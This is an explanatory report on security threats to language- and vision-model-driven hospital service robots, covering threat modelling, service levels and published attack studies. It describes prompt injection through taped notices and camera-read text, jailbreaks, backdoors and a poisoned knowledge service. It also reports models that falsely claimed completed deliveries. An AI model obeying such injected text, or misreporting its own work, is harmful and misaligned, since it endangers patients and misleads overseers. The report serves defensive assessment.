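# Security of language and vision-language models in service robots and navigation systems

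## How language and vision models steer a service robot

A service robot does useful tasks for people outside industrial production, such as delivery, guiding, cleaning or care. Engineers traditionally fixed in advance which commands a robot accepted and what it did in response. Many newer designs use models trained on very large collections of text and images for part of this work. A large language model (LLM) interprets the instruction and writes a plan. A vision-language model (VLM) relates images to text, so that the robot can recognise an object, describe a scene or choose a direction. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns images and an instruction directly into robot actions. Vision-and-language navigation (VLN) is the task of reaching a place by following a verbal instruction and using camera images.

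Language and vision models make robots easier to talk to, but they also give outsiders new ways to misdirect, stop or slow them. The points where an outsider can interfere depend on what the robot's parts send each other, and a single errand shows most of these exchanges. For example, a nurse puts a box of tablets into the drawer of a hospital delivery robot and says, "take this medicine to room 12".

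### From the nurse's sentence to the wheels

Six parts handle the request, roughly in this order, though the planner and the VLM may take several turns before the robot arrives.

| Part | Receives | Returns | Usual place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Sound from the microphone | The request as text | Robot or cloud |
| LLM planner | The text, a list of skills, results of earlier steps | The next skill to run, with its details | Cloud, sometimes a local server |
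| VLM scene recognition | A camera image and a question or object name | A description, or the object's position in the image | Local server or cloud |
| Semantic map search | A place or object in words | A position and heading | Local server or robot |
| Path planner | That goal, the robot's position, known obstacles | A route | Robot |
| Motor controller | The route and the robot's current motion | Wheel commands | Robot |

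Cloud speech recognisers can be more accurate than on-device ones, but they send audio from the ward outside the building. *Human–Robot Interaction in Indoor Mobile Robotics* links this privacy concern to growing interest in on-device recognition.

*VLM-based multi-agent architecture for multifunctional robotic health attendant (RHA)* (Kim, Windle and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed wheeled robot that fetched a medicine bottle in an empty patient room at Nebraska Medicine. Its planner is a VLM, which here also does the LLM's job. The model has a list of 28 tools, each with a name, a plain-language description, the inputs it needs and the fields it returns. The model selects a tool, ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the message history, and the model then selects again. One delivery took 19 tool calls and a little over two and a half minutes. The model used 42 to 67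 seconds of that time.

Finding the bottle was itself a small chain. A VLM specialised in locating things drew a box around the named object, a second model marked the object's exact pixels, and the software combined the centre of those pixels with the depth camera's reading to get a position in space. The team used a specialist because a general VLM recognised the bottle but put the box in the wrong place. Even the specialist often failed until the command mentioned that the bottle was white. (Our nurse's robot already has the tablets in its drawer, so its VLM has other work, such as reading door signs and recognising a blocked corridor.)

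The system then has to convert "Room 12" into coordinates. Kim and colleagues saved each location by hand, clicking points on a floor map. The more flexible method is a semantic map, whose cells record what is there so that software can search it with words. *Spatial and Semantic Reasoning for LLM-Driven Robot Navigation via MCP* (Lee, Park and Kim, 2026) describes a sparse version. As a simulated robot explored a warehouse, the LLM wrote a record at each stopping point, with a name, a description, the landmarks in view and the robot's position and heading. When a later request arrives, the system retrieves the records, the LLM picks the one that fits, and the stored position becomes the goal.

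The robot reached the fire-extinguisher waypoint in all 30 trials with each of two LLMs when told that there was a fire and that it should go to the tool for it. When told to go to the smallest room, it succeeded in 26 of 30 trials with one LLM and 28 of 30 with the other. The failures came from mistaking a corridor for a room or misjudging sizes. The warehouse had two rooms and the extinguisher was already in the records, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the robot would perform in a ward with twenty similar doors.

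The remaining components are conventional. The path planner computes a route to the goal around known obstacles, and the motor controller converts the route into wheel speeds. Neither interprets the user's instruction, so if an earlier component mistakenly sends the coordinates of room 21, the planner will still compute a smooth, collision-free route there. The robot can therefore drive to the wrong room without any component reporting a fault.

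Published systems divide the chain between computers in broadly similar ways. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) models a robot with its own sensors and controller, a nearby "edge" server that processes images and assembles the model's input, and an LLM in the cloud. In *ABot-N0* (2026), a navigation system, the planner runs on a cloud server while a VLA and the controller run on a small computer aboard the robot. The onboard VLA produces two outputs a second and loses about 3% of its performance to fit on that computer, but this setup lets the robot keep avoiding obstacles when the network drops. The dementia-care system in *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026) keeps real-time sensing near the robot and stores user profiles and long-term records in the cloud.

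Lisondra, Benhabib and Nejat (2025) argue in *Embodied AI with Foundation Models for Mobile Service Robots* that robots in hospitals and homes often cannot rely continuously on remote servers because of delay, unstable connections and privacy. Functions that must react within a second therefore tend to run on the robot itself. If such a robot loses its connection, it may still stop for a trolley but be unable to work out a new request.

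### Three designs, and what each leaves to inspect

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 96 papers on the security and privacy of such robots, write the middle of the chain as two functions. Let $u$ be the instruction and $o_{\le t}$ everything that the robot has observed up to time $t$. Then

$$p_t = \mathcal{G}(u, o_{\le t}), \qquad a_t = \Pi(o_{\le t}, p_t),$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ produces a plan $p_t$ and $\Pi$ turns the plan into an action $a_t$. For someone who has to assess the robot, a good deal depends on whether $p_t$ ever exists outside the model.

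In the first design, an LLM calls fixed skills. The plan is a list of skill names with their details (go to room 12, announce the delivery, unlock the drawer), and code that engineers wrote and tested carries out each skill. Kim and colleagues use this design with a VLM as the planner. *ActOR* (2026) also uses it, with an LLM planning for a humanoid that clears objects from a mock operating room. The LLM draws on pre-programmed skills and a live digital copy of the room, and plans again when a step fails.

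The second design uses a VLM to ground words in a map, which means matching "the pharmacy" or "the nearest extinguisher" to a particular spot. Lee and colleagues' system works this way, using LLMs that also accept images. It outputs a position that a person or a program can mark on a floor plan before the robot moves. Some errors are then obvious at once, such as a goal in the middle of a corridor when the request was for a room.

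A vision-language-action (VLA) model performs both functions. In the same notation, it computes something closer to $a_t = F(u, o_{\le t})$, without a separate plan that a person could read. An assessor can still record the model's inputs and the robot's movements, but there may be no written explanation of why the robot turned left. Kim and colleagues rejected a VLA for this reason, arguing that a clinical robot needs behaviour that a person can inspect and control. This was a design judgement, since they did not run a VLA for comparison.

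*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a mixed design from Google DeepMind, in which a VLM plans and tracks a task and a VLA performs the movements. A robot like this can have a readable plan but an unreadable step between the plan and the movements, and a check on the plan does not cover that step.

A readable plan also doesn't guarantee that the robot carried it out. Kim and colleagues ran the delivery ten times with each of three models. The largest open model completed all ten. A small commercial model once skipped the final approach, opened the gripper early and reported a successful delivery. The smallest model stopped partway in four trials and reported success each time. The software treated any reply without a tool call as the end of the job and never compared the executed steps with the plan. Ten trials per model are too few for a reliable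 failure rate, but whatever the rate, the list of calls that the software executed is a much more trustworthy record than the model's own summary.

### Robots already at work

Product announcements rarely make clear which design a robot uses. One example is Moxi, which carries medicines and laboratory samples in more than 25 US hospitals. Diligent Robotics (2025) announced the robot's second version with a new "AI foundation model". Robotics and Automation News (2025) described an end-to-end action model under development for navigation and handling, which would put Moxi near the third design. When the rollout began, Diligent Robotics (2026) described a "World Model" that learns from the fleet's experience. None of these descriptions specifies whether an LLM or VLM helps choose where Moxi goes. The company does say that training happens in the cloud and that all safety and autonomy behaviours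 run on the robot, which can finish a delivery without Wi-Fi.

DQIndia's *AI robotics, DTs, and MONAI* identifies the LLM in Foxconn's Nurabot, a nursing robot for transport tasks, as FoxBrain, which runs in the company's data centre and handles speech and language. This description does not establish that FoxBrain also chooses routes. NVIDIA (2026), which supplies the computing platform, reports that Nurabot completed field validation at Taichung Veterans General Hospital in 2025 and is now entering further hospitals. The summary of NVIDIA's announcement describes the robot as already running on NemoClaw, a blueprint for deploying autonomous software agents, but the body supports only the narrower, safer claim that Foxconn is piloting NemoClaw for future deployments.

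Google DeepMind's vision-language-action models (VLAs) are at an earlier stage. Parada reports demonstrations on Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid, access for selected partners, and a version that runs on the robot without a network connection. Anyone buying or assessing one of these machines has to ask the maker which model makes each decision and whose computer it runs on.

### What an outsider can now influence

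Gong and colleagues divide robots into three generations. The first repeated programmed movements in controlled settings. The second built maps and computed routes, but had no information about what a room or an object was for. The third uses foundation models, a broad family that includes LLMs, VLMs and VLAs. Among the earlier care robots that Kim and colleagues describe, Hobbit accepted command words, Lio matched keywords and HoLLiECares matched requests to preset intents. An odd sentence usually matched nothing, and an attacker generally had to feed a sensor false input or break into a network.

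Those older routes remain open, but ordinary words, signs and objects can now also change what the robot decides to do. *Large language model-based task planning for service robots* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys planners that work from text, images, sound and mixtures of them, and any of these inputs can carry a message from a stranger. For example, only clinicians may ask Kim and colleagues' robot to observe a patient, and the task agent's instructions state that rule as an English sentence. If nothing else enforces the rule, it holds only as long as the model applies that sentence correctly, regardless of what other text it receives.

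Security engineers classify possible damage by which of three properties it affects. *Confidentiality* means that only authorised people learn what the system holds, such as patients' names or camera images of the ward. *Integrity* means that nobody can improperly alter the information or the decisions based on it, so that when a nurse sends the robot to room 12, it goes to room 12. *Availability* is the share of scheduled time in which the robot can do its task, and an attack on it may leave the robot standing in a corridor. The hospital sets service levels that define how long such an interruption may last. Nagaraja and colleagues add physical safety as a separate objective, because a wrong output can cause a collision.

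An *attack surface* is a place where an adversary can first act on information that the system uses, such as the microphone, a door sign in view of the camera, or the map file. A *trust boundary* is a line that data crosses when it passes from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. Nagaraja and colleagues draw one around the local server and another around the robot. They leave the cloud LLM outside both and treat its output as advice that always needs checking.

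Attacks differ in how much the attacker must know. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) defines *white-box* access as full knowledge of the system, including the model's weights and the robot's programming interface. With *black-box* access, the attacker can only supply inputs, such as by speaking to the robot. *Gray-box* access lies between them; the attacker might know which LLM the robot uses but not how its motor controllers work. White-box tests are good at finding the worst case, but a visitor on the ward has something much closer to black-box access.

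Four kinds of attack recur in the research:

- *Prompt injection* is text from an untrusted source that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. A notice taped to a wall could do this if the robot's camera reads it and the planner acts on it.
- A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model comply with a request its safety training should refuse. Here the person giving the order is usually the attacker.
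- An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered to make a model err. On a printed pattern or a physical thing it becomes an adversarial patch or object, and may look quite harmless to a passer-by.
- A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model before deployment and activates later with a trigger. Until then the robot can pass ordinary tests.

It is harder to judge whether an attack has succeeded on a robot than on a chatbot. Huang and colleagues note that a command to move forward is safe in open space and dangerous beside a person, so a filter that checks only the words cannot distinguish the two cases. They also report that jailbreaks designed for chatbots often fail on robots because the resulting plan contains logical errors or calls functions that the robot does not have. Conversely, a model may refuse aloud and still issue the harmful commands.

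Most studies report an *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of trials in which an attack reaches the goal the study defined. One team may count a harmful plan on the screen as a success, while another counts only trials in which the robot enters the wrong room. The same attack on the same robot could have a high ASR under the first definition and an ASR close to zero under the second, so the figure means little unless the reader knows what the researchers counted.

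## Setting the service levels that an attack could break

To tell whether an attack has made a robot worse, an assessor needs to know how well it worked before. The assessor therefore writes down the service levels the hospital needs, in numbers, before listing the threats. These levels are the robot's *quality of service* (QoS). If a tester later finds a way to make the robot hesitate for four seconds, the team can check the levels to see whether that delay matters. Xie, He and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting Vision-Language Model-Driven Navigation Services via Adversarial Object Fusion*, criticise earlier research on attacks for leaving out service quality.

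Suppose the hospital in the medicine delivery example runs 20 robots for 16 hours a day. Its first sheet of requirements might look like this. The targets are illustrative, and real ones would depend on how long a ward can wait for its medicine.

| Service level | What the assessor records | Illustrative target |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Trips that end in the right room with the tablets handed over | 95% of trips |
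| Path efficiency | Success weighted by path length (SPL) | 0.85 or more |
| Response time | Time from the end of the request to the robot's first correct action | 3 seconds for 95% of requests, 10 seconds for 99% |
| Availability | Minutes lost, and the length of each stop | 99%, with no stop longer than 15 minutes |
| Reaction to real hazards | Staged hazards handled correctly, and stops without any hazard | Every staged hazard; at most one needless stop per robot per day |

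### Reaching the room, and by what route

Task success rate is the share of trips that end as requested, and the main difficulty in measuring it is deciding what counts as the end of a trip. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) sets out the recommendations of a working group on navigation research. The robot has to signal that it has finished, and the evaluator judges its position at that moment, so a robot that passes room 12 on its way somewhere else has not succeeded. The group also measures the remaining distance along a route that the robot could drive, because a robot in room 11 may be half a metre from room 12 in a straight line but a long way from its door. By default, the robot must finish within twice its own width of the goal.

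The signal is necessary but doesn't prove that a delivery took place, because one of the models Kim and colleagues tested reported deliveries it had not made. The assessor also needs the robot's position from another source and confirmation that a person took the tablets.

A robot can also reach the right room by a wasteful route. Anderson and colleagues' measure for this, SPL, gives each successful trip a score for its directness and each failed trip a zero, then takes the average:

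$$\mathrm{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} S_k \min\left(1, \frac{L_k}{P_k}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of trips, $S_k$ is 1 if trip $k$ succeeded and 0 if it failed, $L_k$ is the length of the shortest route and $P_k$ is the length of the route the robot drove. A successful 60-metre trip scores 0.67 if the shortest route was 40 metres.

Anderson and colleagues point out that SPL is 0.5 both when half the trips fail and the rest follow the shortest route, and when every trip succeeds but takes twice the necessary distance. An attack that sends robots on detours could therefore produce the same SPL as one that makes half the deliveries fail, so the table lists task success separately. The working group expected 0.5 to be a good score in complex buildings that the robot had never seen. A hospital robot with a map of its wards should do much better.

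SPL also leaves out time. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) notes that pausing or turning on the spot does not lower a robot's SPL score, and that the shortest route is often not the fastest. A robot could stand in a corridor for ten minutes, finish the shortest route and still score a perfect 1. An evaluation of delay therefore also has to record how long the trip takes.

Long errands need stricter targets for each part than for the whole. As an illustrative calculation, take a trip of four legs: from the pharmacy to the lift, from the lift to the ward, along the ward to the room, and back to the charging dock. If each leg succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, the whole trip succeeds with probability

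$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81.$$

For the trip to succeed 95% of the time, each of its four legs would need to succeed about 98.7% of the time, assuming the legs fail independently. That assumption is often false. If each leg succeeds 95% of the time and the same faulty map spoils all four on the same days, the trip could succeed as often as 95% of the time. If the failures never coincide, it succeeds 80% of the time. Success per leg is also worth recording because it shows where on the route the trouble starts.

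### Response time and the distance covered while waiting

A robot keeps moving while its model computes an answer, unless other software stops it. The distance it covers before standing still is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ the time before it begins to brake and $a$ its deceleration. For an illustrative robot that drives at 1 m/s, waits 1.5 seconds for its model and then brakes at 1 m/s², this gives 1.5 metres of waiting and 0.5 metres of braking, or 2.0 metres in all. Someone who steps out of a doorway a metre and a half ahead and stands still would be hit at full speed.

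Collision avoidance therefore cannot wait for the LLM's output. If software on the robot reads the distance sensors and starts braking after 0.1 seconds, the same robot stops in 0.6 metres, whatever the LLM is doing. The stopping-distance requirement applies to this local software, and the assessor should test it with the LLM switched off.

The model still needs a time limit for the rest of its work, and engineers set this limit using percentiles. The 99th percentile is the time within which 99% of answers arrive. An average is less suitable because a model with a mean response time of 1.5 seconds might answer 99 requests in one second each and take 51 seconds to answer the hundredth. Slow answers matter more when an errand needs many of them. Kim and colleagues' delivery took 19 tool calls. If one call in a hundred is slow, independently of the others, about one such delivery in six will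 include a slow call.

The software has to stop waiting for the model's answer after some time limit. It can then put the robot into a *fallback mode*, a reduced service that the robot can safely keep up without the language or vision-language model. The hospital should also write down this limit and what the robot does once it is reached, because an attacker who can't change the model's answers may still be able to delay them.

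### Deadlines for the messages between components

Many robots pass data between their components through ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System. A component *publishes* messages on a named channel, called a topic, and other components *subscribe* to it. ROS 2's documentation, *Quality of Service settings*, uses the term QoS in a narrower sense, for rules about the delivery of individual messages. These rules help engineers notice quickly when part of the robot has stopped sending messages.

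The *deadline* setting is the longest expected gap between two messages on a topic. For a camera that publishes ten images a second, engineers might choose 0.2 seconds. If no image arrives in that time, ROS 2 can notify both the publisher and the subscriber.

*Liveliness* concerns whether a publisher is still working, and the *lease duration* is how long it may go without signaling that it is. In automatic mode, a message from any of a component's publishers renews the lease for all of them, so a planner that has stopped sending destinations still counts as alive if it keeps sending routine status messages. In "manual by topic" mode, each publisher must confirm that it is alive on its own topic, which would expose this fault if the code that produces the destinations also sends the confirmation.

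The default values offer little protection because the underlying software usually treats an unspecified duration as infinite, so no deadline ever passes and no lease runs out. Setting a deadline only on the subscriber is worse. A subscriber that asks for a deadline of 0.2 seconds will not connect to a publisher left at the default, so no messages flow between them. A hurried security improvement can therefore disable the robot even without an attack. ROS 2 can report the mismatch if engineers have written code to receive the report.

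When a deadline is missed, ROS 2 runs whatever function the developers have attached to that event. If they have attached none, the robot keeps moving. The simplest test is to unplug the camera while the robot is driving down an empty corridor and time how long the robot takes to slow down.

A deadline suits a steady stream such as camera images, but an LLM planner responds only to requests, so ordinary code has to time each one. The *lifespan* setting is also useful for commands because ROS 2 discards any message older than the limit, which keeps the robot from acting on a destination delayed half a minute by a congested network. None of these settings validate the content of a message, so an order to go to room 21 instead of room 12 can still get through if it arrives on time.

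### How much lost time the fleet can absorb

An availability target limits how much time the fleet can lose to these interruptions each day. For illustration, the 20 robots working 16 hours a day provide 320 robot-hours. A 99% target allows 1% of that, 3.2 hours or 192 minutes, for all stops across the fleet. If a member of staff needs six minutes to find and restart a stopped robot, the hospital can have up to 32 stops a day and still meet the target.

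That allowance comes to fewer than two stops per robot. A visitor who stopped one robot every half hour throughout the working day would use it all up, and ordinary faults would then push the fleet below its target.

The percentage also doesn't show how the lost time is distributed. The same 192 minutes could be one robot out of service for more than three hours, which the other nineteen might cover without much difficulty. It could also be the whole fleet stopped for nine and a half minutes because every robot depends on the same cloud model. A ward waiting for an urgent medicine would notice the second case much more. The hospital should therefore limit both the length of a single stop and the number of robots that may be out at once.

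It also has to define what counts as available. A robot that avoids people and finishes its current trip but can't understand a new request is not fully in service. Recording the minutes in fallback mode separately avoids a dispute, after the first network failure, over whether the robot was available.

### How often robots fail without an attacker

Targets like 95% are demanding for current research systems. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, tested representative systems on a physical robot in ten scenes. One method, which turns colour images directly into movements, succeeded in 61% of trials in simulation and 22% in the real world. Another, which first chooses an intermediate point and then uses a separate controller to drive there, succeeded in 51% of real-world trials. The best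 published systems exceed 85% in idealised simulations, so a supplier's simulation score is very weak evidence of how a robot will perform on a ward.

The gap between 22% and 51% is consistent with the argument for separating planning from driving, but Wang and colleagues limit the finding to the configurations they tested. Their task is also harder than a hospital delivery in one important way, because they define VLN as navigating unfamiliar surroundings without a map.

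Results on household tasks are similar. *Butter-Bench* (2025) tests LLM-controlled robots on errands built around passing the butter. The best model completed 40% of the tasks on average, while people completed 95%. The models' results varied widely by task. Three of the six models found the package in every trial of the search task, but none scored above 20% when the robot had to wait for someone to confirm the pick-up, and people scored only 67% on that task. No model ever completed the task of noticing an absence. The models' scores all move in steps of 20 points, which suggests about five trials per task, and newer models may do better. Still, a robot that finds room 12 but leaves before anyone has taken the tablets has failed its delivery, so a hospital should set a target for the handover as well as for the journey.

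These failures came from ordinary difficulty. *On the Vulnerability of LLM/VLM-Controlled Robotics*, a study by Wu, Chakraborty and colleagues led by the University of Maryland, reports the effect of someone making small changes to a robot's instructions or images without hiding a malicious command in them. The changes reduced success on object-handling tasks by 22.2% in one robotic system and 14.6% in another.

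*Highlighting the Safety Concerns of Deploying LLMs/VLMs in Robotics* (Wu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, gives the results for each kind of change. The team tested VIMA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm from text and images, in 150 scenarios for each of four tasks. They reworded the instruction or altered the image, then compared the results with runs where both were unchanged. The table shows the success rates for two of the tasks.

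| Change to the input | Moving a named object | Picking up objects in order, then restoring them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 48.0% |
| Simple rewording | 76.7% | 16.0% |
| Synonyms for adjectives | 66.7% | 10.7% |
| Blurred image | 98.7% | 39.3% |
| Random noise in the image | 98.0% | 17.3% |
| Rotated image | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| Cropped image | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| Distorted image | 12.0% | 0.0% |

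VIMA's output includes positions, which helps explain the results for rotation, cropping and distortion. If the picture turns while the table stays where it is, the objects are no longer where the picture shows them. A knock to the camera mount could have a similar effect. Noise changed the image far more by the team's similarity measure, but did almost no harm in the simpler task. An assessor therefore can't judge how dangerous a change is by how different the picture looks.

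The figures for synonyms may overstate the robot's weakness, because some of the "synonyms" may have described a different object. Wu and colleagues used another model, GPT-4-Turbo, to judge whether a rewording had kept the original content. In the task of moving a named object, simple rewordings scored 0.79 and changed adjectives only 0.13. The simple rewordings are therefore the fairer test, and they still lowered performance by 22 percentage points.

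Wu and colleagues also model how errors build up over a long errand. If the robot makes a mistake with probability $\delta$ at each step, and one mistake spoils every step after it, the total error over $T$ steps grows roughly as $\delta T^2$. They call this total a probability, but it can exceed 1, so it makes more sense as the expected number of wrong steps. With a 1% chance of error per step, a twenty-step errand would have about two wrong steps on average, compared with 0.2 if mistakes didn't spoil later steps.

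VIMA is an older model that moves objects in a simulator. Its percentages do not transfer to a delivery robot in a corridor, but the same method can be used there. To set a baseline before testing an attack, the assessor runs the same trips with the requests that different nurses would naturally use, in different light, and with the camera slightly misaligned.

An attack success rate (ASR) can overstate an attack's effect if the system's failure rate without the attack isn't reported. In the sequential task, VIMA failed in 52% of the trials without an attack and in 84% after simple rewording. A study that counted every failure as a success for the attacker would report an ASR of 84%, although the rewording added only 32 percentage points. An attack that makes the robot go to one particular wrong room is easier to measure because a robot rarely ends up in that room by accident, but the assessor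 should still check how often it does.

### When one requirement works against another

The last row of the hospital's sheet, correct reaction to real hazards, has two numbers, one for reactions to real hazards and one for needless stops, because either alone is easy to satisfy. A robot could avoid hitting anyone by never moving, or avoid needless stops by ignoring every warning. Testers have to stage real hazards, such as a person stepping into the robot's path or a spoken warning of a spill. They also have to run the robot during ordinary hours, around trolleys, conversations and televisions, and count the needless stops.

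Improving one of these two numbers tends to worsen the other. A robot that stops readily is safer when a warning is real but easier to disable, because an attacker only has to produce something that looks or sounds like a warning. Requiring more evidence before the robot stops reduces needless stops, but at some point it will fail to stop when a nurse warns that a child is behind it.

*Comprehensive Guide to Home Robot Security* (Hashemi and Hung, 2025) reviews research on home robots and related systems and finds conflicts of this kind. Security features, privacy and safety requirements can work against one another, and limited computing power and battery capacity restrict the protections that a robot can run. The review recommends choosing when to apply each protection, and how strongly, to balance security with performance. One work it covers degrades the images that a remotely operated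 robot sends, to protect the people in them. On the ward, the same measure could stop a VLM in the cloud from reading a door number.

They propose moving demanding security work to the cloud or nearby servers to address the shortage of computing power. This is reasonable for work that can wait, such as searching the day's logs for suspicious commands. But if the robot needs remote approval before every movement, each lost connection uses up some of the 192 minutes.

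Hashemi and Hung also advise putting safety and privacy before availability in a home robot. They drew this judgement from the literature and did not test it on robots. It seems right for a vacuum cleaner, since a missed afternoon of cleaning harms nobody. The ranking is less clear in a hospital, where a late medicine can itself be a safety problem. A robot that only carries linen could reasonably have a lower availability target than one that carries urgent drugs, even if both use the same hardware and model.

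Some conflicts shrink when the requirement treats stopping and restarting the robot separately. Anyone nearby might be allowed to stop it immediately, without identification, while only staff or a sensor check can restart it. This protects the person in front of the robot, but it makes every false alarm last until the check is complete. If the check takes six minutes, the hospital can again tolerate only 32 stops a day; if an automatic check takes one minute, it can tolerate 192. The hospital also has to specify where the robot may stand, because a robot that halts when a fire alarm sounds and blocks the fire door has still met a requirement to stop quickly.

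## Mapping where untrusted information enters

Once the hospital has set its service levels, the assessor has to find every place where an outsider could affect one of them. Security engineers usually start with a *data flow diagram*, a drawing of how information moves through a system. It has four kinds of element. An *external entity* is a person or system outside the robot service, such as a nurse or a cloud LLM. A *process* handles information, a *data store* keeps it, and a *data flow*, drawn as an arrow, is its movement from one element to another.

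The assessor first draws the whole robot service as one box, with arrows to everything outside it. A second drawing splits the box into its parts. The assessor then adds the trust boundaries and lists every arrow that crosses one. The drawing is worth comparing with a recording of the robot's network traffic, because nobody will examine an arrow that was left out.

### A worked example with six crossings

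Nagaraja and colleagues apply this method to their model of a ground robot and split its local server into five processes. One takes requests, one turns camera images into scene descriptions, one assembles the prompt, and one exchanges messages with the LLM. The fifth, the orchestrator, matches the LLM's plan to the robot's skills and sends the commands. The robot is a sixth process. Three data stores hold the task memory, the list of skills, and the prompt texts with their safety rules.

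Information crosses the trust boundaries around the server and the robot at six places. For each, the last column of the table gives one way an attacker could stop or delay the service.

| Crossing | What passes | Possible interruption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. User and server | Requests in, status reports out | A flood of malformed requests blocks genuine ones |
| 2. Server and cloud LLM | Prompts out, plans back | A crafted input causes very long reasoning or endless tool calls |
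| 3. Fixed camera and server | Video in | Someone jams or ends the video connection |
| 4. Outside services | Maps, documents and other data, sent to the server or to the cloud LLM | An outage stalls planning |
| 5. Server and robot, by wireless | Commands out, status and sensor data back | Jamming cuts the robot off, perhaps while it is still carrying out its last command |
| 6. Robot and surroundings | Movement out, observations in | Someone blinds the camera |

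The return flows need as much attention as the commands. If an attacker alters a status message at crossing 5, the server may record a finished delivery while the robot is still in the corridor. An altered report at crossing 1 could hide the unfinished delivery from the nurse.

Nagaraja and colleagues examine each crossing with STRIDE, a checklist whose name comes from the initials of six threat types:

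- *Spoofing* is pretending to be someone or something else. A visitor who logs in with a nurse's password can send the robot wherever the nurse could.
- *Tampering* is changing information without permission, for example by turning "room 12" into "room 21" on its way to the robot.
- *Repudiation* is denying an action when no reliable record can prove it. If tablets go missing, the hospital may be unable to establish who sent the robot to the wrong room.
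- *Information disclosure* is exposing information to someone who should not have it, such as an eavesdropper who learns which rooms the robot visits.
- *Denial of service* is making the service unavailable or too slow to use.
- *Elevation of privilege* is gaining rights that nobody granted, as when an account that may only request deliveries can also change the robot's speed limit.

Some types of threat apply only to certain elements. An attacker can impersonate an external entity, and the entity can deny what it did. A data flow is open to tampering, disclosure and denial of service. A data store is open to those three and to repudiation, and a process is open to all six. The assessor therefore has eleven questions to ask about the nurse's request, with two about the nurse, three about the message and six about the software that receives it.

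Repudiation is a threat at every crossing in this model because no component keeps a log protected from tampering. After a collision, the hospital could not tell whether the cause was a staff request, the LLM's plan, a false sensor reading or a change made on the network.

The team look for known attacks listed in three public catalogues. MITRE ATT&CK covers intrusions into computers and networks, MITRE ATLAS covers attacks on machine learning, and the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications covers problems such as prompt injection. An assessor needs all three because different kinds of attack can occur at the same crossing. On the wireless link, for example, an attacker could intercept commands or distort sensor data, and the link also carries the camera's image of any malicious sign. If a hospital hires one team to test its network and another to test its models, both should test that link.

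### Three routes from an entry point to the wheels

Nagaraja and colleagues trace three attacks through to the robot's movement, because a list of threats at each crossing doesn't show how an attack gets from one crossing to the next.

One attack path begins with a malicious instruction in ordinary language, sent through the normal request channel. The user interface checks the instruction's format but cannot detect malicious intent. The server combines the instruction with the safety rules, task memory and scene description, and the cloud LLM returns an unsafe plan. The orchestrator matches each step to a skill and sends the commands, and the robot drives towards an obstacle or into a restricted area. For the attack to succeed, the system must accept the instruction, the LLM must produce an unsafe plan, and every later component must fail to block it.

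Here, nothing between the user and the robot independently judges the plan, so safety depends entirely on the model that the attacker is trying to mislead. A *plan checker*, a component separate from the planner, would provide that judgement by approving or blocking a plan before the robot executes it.

Another attack starts with text that someone places in view of a fixed camera. Software on the server describes the scene in words, including the attacker's text. The server puts this description into the same prompt as the nurse's request, and the LLM may follow the attacker's text as an instruction. Once the image has become text, the system doesn't enforce any distinction between the attacker's words and the nurse's. A misleading image can therefore change the whole plan, whereas in a conventional vision system it would typically cause a wrong label.

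The remaining route is a service that the cloud LLM consults while planning, such as a knowledge base. An attacker who controls the service returns a false site policy that relaxes the obstacle-avoidance rules, and the LLM uses it in the plan. The LLM's provider queries the service directly, so the hospital's server has no record of the exchange and cannot inspect the answer. The hospital could switch off the provider's tools and have its own server fetch outside information instead. The server might still receive a false policy, but it could log and check it.

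Any of these attacks can outlast the request that started it if the false text reaches the task memory or the stored safety rules. The server would then add that text to later prompts without further action by the attacker.

Each route is based on at least one published attack, but Nagaraja and colleagues did not test any route from start to finish on a robot. The checks are missing from the architecture they drew, but a commercial robot may already have some of them. The supplier should be able to demonstrate this, for instance by giving an unsafe plan directly to the component that is supposed to reject it. The diagram also has to match the robot. If the LLM runs on board, network attacks on its prompts are no longer possible, but all the processing depends on one small computer.

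### Two maps of the wider research

A diagram of one architecture doesn't help much in sorting attacks on many different robots. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts vulnerabilities by whether they arise outside the system, inside it or from a combination of the two. These categories are too broad to help a hospital decide where to put a security check.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, classify each attack by the first trust boundary it compromises. Terms like "prompt injection" describe how an attack works but not where it gets in, since the injected text may come from a user, a sign, a stored document or another robot. They therefore describe an attack with four separate items,

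$$\mathcal{A} = \langle B_0, M, P, E \rangle,$$

where $B_0$ is the first compromised boundary, $M$ the method, $P$ the path through later parts of the system and $E$ the final effect. There are twelve possible values of $B_0$, which they call attack surfaces.

To classify an attack, an assessor works through twelve yes-or-no questions in a fixed order and stops at the first yes. The first question is whether the attacker planted something during training or distribution, so a backdoor counts as a supply-chain attack even if an object in a corridor activates it months later.

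Gong and colleagues use four layers instead:

- The *foundation model* layer covers the model itself and its training.
- The *embodied system* layer covers everything from sensing to movement within one robot.
- The *supporting ecosystem* layer covers networks, cloud services, suppliers and other robots.
- The *governance* layer covers responsibility, regulation and effects on society.

The review covers 96 papers, chosen from 290 candidates, of which 118 passed a full-text screening. It places each paper in the layer where the risk or protection it studies mainly originates. It also records whether the paper concerns security or privacy and, where applicable, which component is affected, at what stage of the robot's life, and how much access the attacker needs.

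### One printed notice on all three maps

Suppose a visitor tapes up a notice telling delivery robots to leave medicines in a different room. A robot's camera works properly, its VLM reads the notice correctly, and its planner changes the destination.

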